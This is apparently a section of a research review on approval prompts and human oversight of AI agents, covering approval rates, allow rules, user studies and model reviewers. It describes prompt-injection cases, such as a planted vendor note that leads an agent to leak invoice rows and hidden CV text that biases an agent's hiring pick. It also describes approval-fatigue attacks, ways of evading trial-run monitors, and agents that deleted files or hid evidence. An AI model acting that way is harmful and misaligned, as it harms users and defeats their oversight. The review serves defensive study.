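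The better prompt also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test emails, which contained placeholder text that the models objected to. Without those cases, the rate would be about 2%. A real prompt could cause similar refusals if it showed users unexpected technical details.

Showing the prompt on a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine, but the tests never let the attacker tamper with the screen. Tampering is a greater risk for a local agent with an unrestricted shell, since it acts on the machine that displays the prompt.

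Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar defence for agents that control a web browser. Their program reads the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, shows them in the browser's own interface, which a web page cannot alter, and checks them again just before submission. Across the models they tested, attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The approver was again simulated, so blocking every attack depends on someone reading the prompt correctly.

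### What OpenClaw's prompt contains

OpenClaw builds its approval prompt from the actual command, which meets the main condition that Kodathala and colleagues set. The prompt also makes invisible characters visible, so an agent cannot use them to push part of a command out of sight. Of the ten packages the researchers examined, only OpenClaw came with such a prompt.

On a Mac, the approval window shows the full command, with the working folder beneath it, and names the agent and the machine. Long commands scroll, and the user can expand the window to see where the program is stored. Pressing Return alone does not approve the command, so a user who is typing when the window appears is less likely to approve it by accident.

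The window accurately shows the command OpenClaw will run, but the user still has to work out what it will do. A programmer may be able to do this for a short command, but many of OpenClaw's users wanted a general assistant and may never have used a shell.

For some actions, OpenClaw can add a summary of who or what the action affects. For an email, it can give the number of recipients and whether they are outside the organisation; for a payment, the amount and the payee. The component that requests approval has to supply these facts, because OpenClaw does not infer them from the text of a command. A shell command that sends an email may therefore appear without a summary.

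### Identical commands with different effects

Sometimes even an expert cannot predict a command's effect from the approval prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common command that clears out old build files and then recompiles a project, following instructions in a project file. The prompt would be the same whether those instructions delete only the build folder, as in one project, or the source code and the project's history, as in another.

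*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 31 of 290 user reports as cases of uninformative approval.

Wu and colleagues propose running the command before anyone decides whether to approve it. Their system saves the state of an isolated container, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files it changed, which credentials it read and which servers it tried to contact. An approver sees a short report of these effects. If the approver allows the command, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

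The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differed. The approver was a language model.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
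| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model saw only a command's text or a prediction of its effects, it could keep harm low by being suspicious of every command. It could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones only after seeing their actual effects. A person who reads only the command has the same problem, because the text does not show which commands are dangerous.

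A malicious program could detect the trial run and run harmlessly until later, and neither test set included such an attacker. The network also has to stay disconnected during the trial, because restoring the container cannot bring back data that has already been sent out. A command that depends on a reply from an outside server may therefore fail or behave differently.

### A permitted recipient and forbidden data

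In other cases, the prompt correctly shows the action and its immediate effect, but the harm depends on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor.

While reading the invoices, the agent finds an instruction planted in a vendor's note. It follows the instruction, copies the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. The request would pass a destination check, and a prompt listing the exact file and address would show nothing suspicious. The user could recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

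The prompt that Hossain and colleagues designed begins with the user's original instruction, word for word. It also shows the exact file, the recipient and the earlier steps that produced the file. Just above the buttons, it combines these facts in a short statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The prompt does not label this a violation, so the user has to compare the statement with the instruction. The user can also open the records behind each claim.

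### The experiment with 80 volunteers

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each design had 20 participants, and each participant judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct answers about the action | Median time |
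|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the combined effect approved about a quarter, which is still high for a safeguard that a company might present as the user's final control.

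Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when the prompt showed the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when it arranged the same facts around their effect.

The second of these gains is uncertain, partly because the experiment had only 20 people per design. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference or even slightly increased unsafe approvals. There is somewhat better evidence that it saved time, about five seconds per decision compared with the log, although the interval for that estimate almost reaches zero.

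The new arrangement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the combined statement. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. An attacker who knows how the prompt works could exploit this weakness by adding steps.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and participants knew that their job was to review them. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are harmless and the user is busy with something else. Real users would therefore probably approve a larger share of unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe the results as exploratory.

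### When the summary is wrong

The statements participants read were all correct, but in practice a program would have to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files the agent used to create others. If the agent writes a new file after reading several, the monitor assumes the new file may contain data from any of them.

In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 of 80 when its records were complete and 51 of 80 when they were incomplete. Complete records would be difficult to keep for an agent with an unrestricted shell, because the monitor would have to track everything that each command reads and writes.

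A user who trusts a mistaken summary may be worse off than one who has to read the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it put green check marks next to requirements, including some the agent had not met.

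Hossain and colleagues did not test how people respond to a wrong or incomplete summary. Their design lets users inspect the evidence and shows where it is missing, but this helps only if users take the time to look.

### The cost of better prompts

The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the combined statement, which participants also rated as considerably more demanding. An extra 17 seconds is reasonable for one large payment, but Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At the experiment's median times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the combined statement. Few people are likely to spend nearly an hour a day reading prompts that are almost all harmless.

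An approval prompt can also lead people to refuse legitimate requests. Participants approved 110 of 120 legitimate requests with the short description and 103 of 120 with the combined statement, a difference small enough to be chance. If the same rates held where one request in 1,000 is unsafe, users shown the combined statement would refuse about 0.3 more unsafe requests and about 58 more legitimate ones per 1,000. That trade is worthwhile if an unsafe request could empty a bank account, but probably not if it could only spoil a draft.

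Approval fatigue would probably also change these rates over a long day, as "Whether people catch dangerous commands in tests" shows. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by having the agent send many requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against an imperfect approver, even when trusted software wrote the approval prompt and the number of requests was limited.

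A designer can instead save the fuller prompt for a few important decisions. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and asking the user only when the evidence is incomplete. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a similar choice, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions with no prompts, 35% with a prompt for every action, and 31% with prompts only for amounts and new payees. Under the last policy, most successful attacks used actions that no longer required a prompt. The policies ranked differently when the simulated users tired faster or more slowly.

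## How often users approve prompts in daily use

Two companies that make coding agents have published how often users approve prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a figure of 97.1% for Amazon's Kiro.

### What the companies counted

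Between Anthropic's two posts, refusals fell from 7 in 100 prompts to 3 in 100. Neither post explains the change. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer objectionable commands.

The Kiro figure comes from one week of interactive command-line sessions. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, or about 158 in every 1,000, and users refused four or five of those 158 requests. Even a small job can bring several prompts. When Giri and Raina's team asked Kiro to fix a failing test, it used to stop for approval before running the tests, editing the file and running the tests again. One Amazon employee counted 15 requests while Kiro set up a workspace, some for actions as basic as listing the files in a folder.

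Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, in which Claude sets out how it intends to do a whole task, and reject 39% of them. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. It shows that the same users will say no when they have a reason to, but plans and commands are hard to compare. A plan raises questions about the result the user wants, while few people have a view on whether an agent should list a folder. Rejecting a plan may also only mean asking for a change.

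All three posts promote features that replace prompts. Anthropic introduced a model reviewer in its March post and announced it as the default for most subscribers in its August post. Giri and Raina wrote theirs while launching a similar feature. OpenAI has made the same case for Codex, but without giving an approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents the Codex reviewer as a way to avoid choosing between frequent approvals and no oversight. The section "Sandboxes and model reviewers in place of prompts" covers these features.

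A high approval rate helps to sell such a feature, so the companies had a reason to publish it. The numbers are probably sound, since two competitors found nearly the same rate. The claim that the high rate means users are careless needs more evidence.

### Rules and settings that avoid the prompt

Approval rates cover only the prompts that users see, and many users have written allow rules, which let chosen actions run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

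Most of these rules permit almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic's wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The first seems more likely, and would mean that only 1.5% of users have written only narrow rules.

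Other users turn the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Even a single click on a harmless command counts towards the 62%. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted.

Experienced users skip prompts more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each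 step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures do not prove that experience alone changes habits, because people who dislike the prompts may have found a way around them early or stopped using the program.

In a study from outside Anthropic, the security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories and counted the commands that each file allowed without a prompt.

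| Command allowed with any arguments | What it can do | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and start other programs | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Delete files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download or upload data | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| `node` | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

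In about a fifth of these projects, a manipulated agent could have used `curl` to upload the credentials from the earlier example without the user seeing a prompt. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything.

UpGuard's shares for Python and JavaScript are well below Anthropic's 43%, but UpGuard counted files, each covering one project, while Anthropic counted people, who may have a broad rule in only one of many projects. UpGuard also published its count five months before the date of Anthropic's figures, and broad rules were spreading quickly. UpGuard's sample is biased, because developers normally keep these files private and those who publish them may be less careful.

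Users probably created some of these rules while answering a prompt. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover the next variation. The rule may therefore allow a program to run with any arguments. A user who accepts the offer to get back to work also approves future commands that the agent has not yet proposed.

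### Fatigue or preference

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, an independent study, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were describing their own behaviour.

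The interviews suggest why. One participant called reading every request "exhausting". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third said there were too many requests to go through.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a smaller study, found less care. Before testing a new permission system, its 16 participants answered questions about the prompts they already saw. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but the answers suggest that a saved permission may reflect impatience more than trust.

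Salerno and colleagues similarly conclude that designers should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a program stopped asking about similar commands after a tired user approved 50, it would be basing a lasting rule on a lapse of attention.

In the survey, however, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Someone who skims routine prompts but checks deletions carefully could approve nearly everything and still catch the obvious dangers. This habit gives less protection against a manipulated agent, which can choose a command that looks like part of the task.

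The limits people describe are also stricter than the settings many use. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it act as the computer's administrator. But a rule that allows any Python program also gives the agent access to sensitive files. The survey and Anthropic's figures cover different people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some users don't realise how much they have permitted.

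Surveys also suggest that human control is more common than usage records show. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on about 1,100 responses from late April, 63% of technologists said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start without approval prompts, but both figures can be true because a minority of heavy users may account for most of those sessions. Some people may also turn off the prompts but not consider it autopilot because they watch the agent work.

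### Correcting the agent afterwards

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent record of real use, supports the idea that people supervise agents in ways other than approving prompts. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their own messages, and at a similar rate even when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

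Baumann and colleagues do not report how often the developers approved permission prompts, so their data cannot confirm the companies' figures. Their volunteers were also early adopters working in public, who may pay more attention than most users. The logs do show that users can approve nearly every prompt and still pay attention to what the agent does.

Most of this supervision comes too late to stop a harmful command, though. Developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, and their other objections came after it had finished. Objecting afterwards works well for bad code, which the developer can reject or ask the agent to rewrite, but it does not help once an agent has sent a password to a stranger or deleted the only copy of a file.

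### File damage after automatic approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines what happens when review fails, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. In these reports, agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Most of the reports came from GitHub, and more than half involved Claude Code or Codex. They cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

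Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the prompts. In the 31 mentioned earlier, the user saw a prompt, but it contained too little information. These counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

When user review failed, it was usually because nobody looked at the action. In most of those cases, a clearer prompt would have helped only if it also persuaded people to leave prompts on. In one report, a user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

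Failures in the agent software, such as filters that missed a harmful command, contributed to 218 reports, more than users did. Errors by the model contributed to 168. One report can have several causes. Of the incidents and attacks where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files or secrets, 40% ended in permanent loss.

The study cannot show how much riskier it is to work without prompts. The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the collection, only slightly above the roughly one quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. This comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 programs and a longer period. People also have little reason to post about a prompt that worked, so such a collection would rarely include a disaster that someone prevented by clicking "deny".

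### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

The companies' approval rates have a more basic limitation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and two people each review them all.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 25 of 995 | 30 of 995 |
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
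| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses. If a company counts only approvals, a reviewer who stops every attack can look the same as one who stops none.

The reason is that dangerous requests are rare. If a share *d* of requests is dangerous, and a reviewer refuses a share *c* of the dangerous requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the approval rate is

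1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

If *d* is 0.005, as in the example, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% without changing *f* lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point. The change between Anthropic's two accounts was eight times as large. Ordinary differences in what people ask agents to do could easily hide an effect as small as half a point.

An approval rate would be better evidence of how well users catch dangerous requests if such requests were common. If 10% of requests were dangerous, for example, a reviewer who approved 97% of all requests could have refused at most 30% of the dangerous ones. But neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published the share of its prompts that were dangerous, and Anthropic says that most are probably safe and routine.

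Refusals are also ambiguous, because a user may refuse a harmless command for being slow, hard to understand, or part of an approach the user dislikes. Reviewer B might have had good reasons like these for all 30 refusals.

The figures also come from programmers who use coding agents, so they say little about OpenClaw's wider audience.

Telling Reviewer A from Reviewer B requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous. Researchers can plant a dangerous request among ordinary ones and record whether the reviewer refuses it, as in the experiments described in "Whether people catch dangerous commands in tests".

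## Whether people catch dangerous commands in tests

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would approve dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

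The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered prompts. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Claude Code's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

### Fatigue explains only part of the failure

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

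The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would not have made them reliable. The timing of the swap may also have contributed to the drop. Anthropic does not say whether it chose that moment at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

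Code reviewers show a similar change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved, so the reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

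### What a person adds to the model reviewer

Anthropic reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 commands that the model allowed. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

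The model alone caught 937 commands (89.0%) and the testers alone caught 143. Together they would have caught 943 (89.6%). To add the six extra commands to the model's total, the testers would have had to answer every prompt in every session.

People also refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the model allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, instead of 6. Commands that the model misclassifies as harmless probably tend to look harmless to people too. This matters most against an attacker who studies the model and chooses commands it will allow, because the person is then the only reviewer left.

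The experiment did not test people who see only the few requests a model flags as doubtful, and who might read more carefully than people answering every prompt. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepted that the model was a better safeguard than constant prompts but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Weaknesses in the design

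The testers had nothing of their own at risk. Someone who believes a test environment is disposable may sensibly approve a command that deletes everything in it. People guarding their own files would probably catch more dangerous commands. Laboratory studies of rare targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, partly support this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity influenced them more than reward did.

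The study was more realistic because the testers did not know what it measured, and real users do not expect a planted command either. But the testers knew someone was evaluating their work, which may have made them more careful than usual or more eager to finish the coding task.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused everything would catch every dangerous command, so the catch rate alone doesn't measure how well people tell dangerous commands from safe ones. In daily use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt as a harmless one. But after 50 prompts, their catch rate was 5%, hardly above the 3% everyday refusal rate.

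Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the model reviewer the default. It published the counts but not the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. In its chart, Anthropic describes the testers as paid developers but does not state how experienced they were. These gaps make the exact figures uncertain, but the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the model.

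People don't always agree on which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the misses an experimenter counts may therefore be differences of opinion, though this is less likely when the commands are blatantly dangerous, as Anthropic says its own were.

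### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

People did much better in a browser game that Alex Wauters, a software developer, published in 2026. The player approves or denies an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock, and loses points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player missed about a third of the threats.

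| Type of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting destruction, which is often visible in the command itself. They missed theft about three times as often. In the example of the summarised web page, both steps of the theft are among the types players missed most.

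Players had the most trouble catching commands that ran a script by name. The name looked familiar and harmless, but the script sent data to an outside server. Players approved these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent out data or ran unknown code. The game showed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt, but many players apparently read only the command, which suggests that approval prompts can fail when users have to look for the information they need.

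Players of the game also blocked safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine job, and 59% of requests to use a company's internal source of software packages. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

In one case, the agent asked to read the shell's settings file, and 45.9% of players approved. The right answer depended on the player, because some programmers keep secret keys in that file, which the request would leak, while for others it is harmless.

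### Why people did so much better in the game

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the game's players missed about 34% of the threats. Anthropic calls its commands clearly dangerous, so the fairer comparison is probably with the game's obviously destructive commands, of which players missed only 11.7%.

The players expected threats because the game was about finding them. About 34% of the commands they saw were threats, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Many players came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and chose to play a game about security. Time pressure, however, probably made the players less accurate. Misses rose towards the end of a play, but Wauters notes that time pressure rather than fatigue may have been the cause.

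A study of people outside the software industry gives a result between the two. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 answered a prompt for every action, refusing 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approving 94.1% of the necessary ones.

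Participants approved 88% of the agent's requests to phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% of requests to read private messages and 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have approved because they wanted the extra help, so Yan's figure can't be compared directly with the rate at which people catch attacks.

Showing people fewer prompts did not help in such a short test. For a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the participant to review the other ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the people who reviewed everything.

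A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. After adjusting for other differences, Yan estimates that this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who answered every prompt, though the comparison is weaker because some of the group joined after random assignment had ended. The group still reported feeling about as much in control as everyone else.

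The table sets these tests beside the comparison of four prompt designs by Hossain and colleagues.

| Test | Share of requests that were unsafe or unrequested | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, depending on the prompt | 50% | 45.0% to 75.8% |

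People refused roughly half to three-quarters of the bad requests in tests where such requests were common, but refused far less often when they met only one. The tests differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but laboratory research has varied rarity alone.

### How people miss rare targets

In a typical experiment, people look at a series of images and decide whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a particular letter among others. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

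Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. People may become less able to tell targets from other things, or they may demand more evidence before they say that a target is there. Suppose a person catches a share *H* of targets and raises a false alarm on a share *F* of everything else. If *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, the person's sensitivity is

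*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and the threshold for saying "target", called the criterion, is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *c* means fewer catches and fewer false alarms, even if *d′* stays the same.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The shift in criterion grew with the difference in how often targets appeared. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average is probably somewhat exaggerated.

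A change in the criterion could also explain why testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a smaller share of dangerous commands than players in the game. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as people did in daily use, their catch rate of 13.6% would imply a sensitivity of about 0.78. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, people would catch about 65% of dangerous commands and refuse about 35% of harmless ones. Players in the game had a similar catch rate and also blocked many safe commands. The calculation is only an illustration, since the 3% comes from different people and commands differ from X-ray images. But it shows that the testers may have been able to recognise more dangers than they refused.

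Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Agent users get similar feedback, because nearly every approval appears to turn out well. Someone who approves a command that leaks a credential may see no sign of the leak and count that approval as a success too.

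When targets are rare, people also examine fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that there is no target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The equivalent for an approval prompt would be reading only the first few words of a command before approving it.

In laboratory searches, people tend to miss targets that rarely appear. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate this effect, nor did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. Merely disabling an agent program's "approve" button for a few seconds would therefore probably help little.

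Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. When the researchers mixed in extra images with a known target and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the ordinary targets, with hardly any more false alarms. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags to train screeners and monitor their work.

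An agent program could similarly plant harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did for its experiment, and tell users when they miss one. This would also measure each user's catch rate. But the planted targets helped mainly with real targets that resembled them, and attackers can vary their commands. Users would also have to answer more prompts.

### "Are You Sure?"

Anthropic's testers and the game's players saw the dangerous command, but a manipulated agent can also mislead its user in ordinary conversation, without asking for approval. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. They had rigged the agent in every task. In one, hidden text in a CV made the agent favour that candidate. In another, the agent added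 ten dollars to the price of a rival taxi service.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. After the tasks, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Share who noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
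| An alert that interrupted work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% of those who saw the disclaimer correctly described the attack. Even when an alert stopped people at the suspicious output, three-quarters of them reported nothing unusual. A real program would do worse, because it would first have to detect that the output was suspicious.

The differences between the warnings are less certain because Li and colleagues report the group sizes inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 in their method but as 183, 60 and 60 in their results. If the figures in the results are correct, the alert outperformed the reminder by only three people.

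The alert seems to have helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. In the cover-letter task, it raised the share of people who noticed from 6.3% to 40%. In the email task, where people would have had to investigate what the agent had done with their messages, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected and trusted it more.

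Technical experts were slightly less likely than other participants to notice a problem (6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer). Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the output and take the process behind it for granted. The difference could be due to chance, but the experts clearly had no large advantage. Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems also did not predict whether they noticed any.

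The participants did not have to approve or deny anything, so these figures do not measure how often people catch dangerous commands. Some attacks also left few visible signs. In the email task, for instance, the agent deleted the evidence. The study is still relevant to approval prompts, because a user who does not suspect that someone is steering the agent has little reason to question its requests.

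Knowing about the danger does not seem to solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' study, participants rated the medical task as the most serious, but only 7.3% noticed the attack in it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, of whom 73% knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who did were no more likely to report approving actions carefully. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause serious harm reported more approvals without close review for six of seven types of action. People who use agents most may simply hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

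### Older research on warnings

The idea behind approval fatigue is older than AI agents, and security researchers call it habituation. People who often see a warning in harmless situations come to underestimate the risk. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) therefore advises browser makers to avoid warning people when nothing is wrong.

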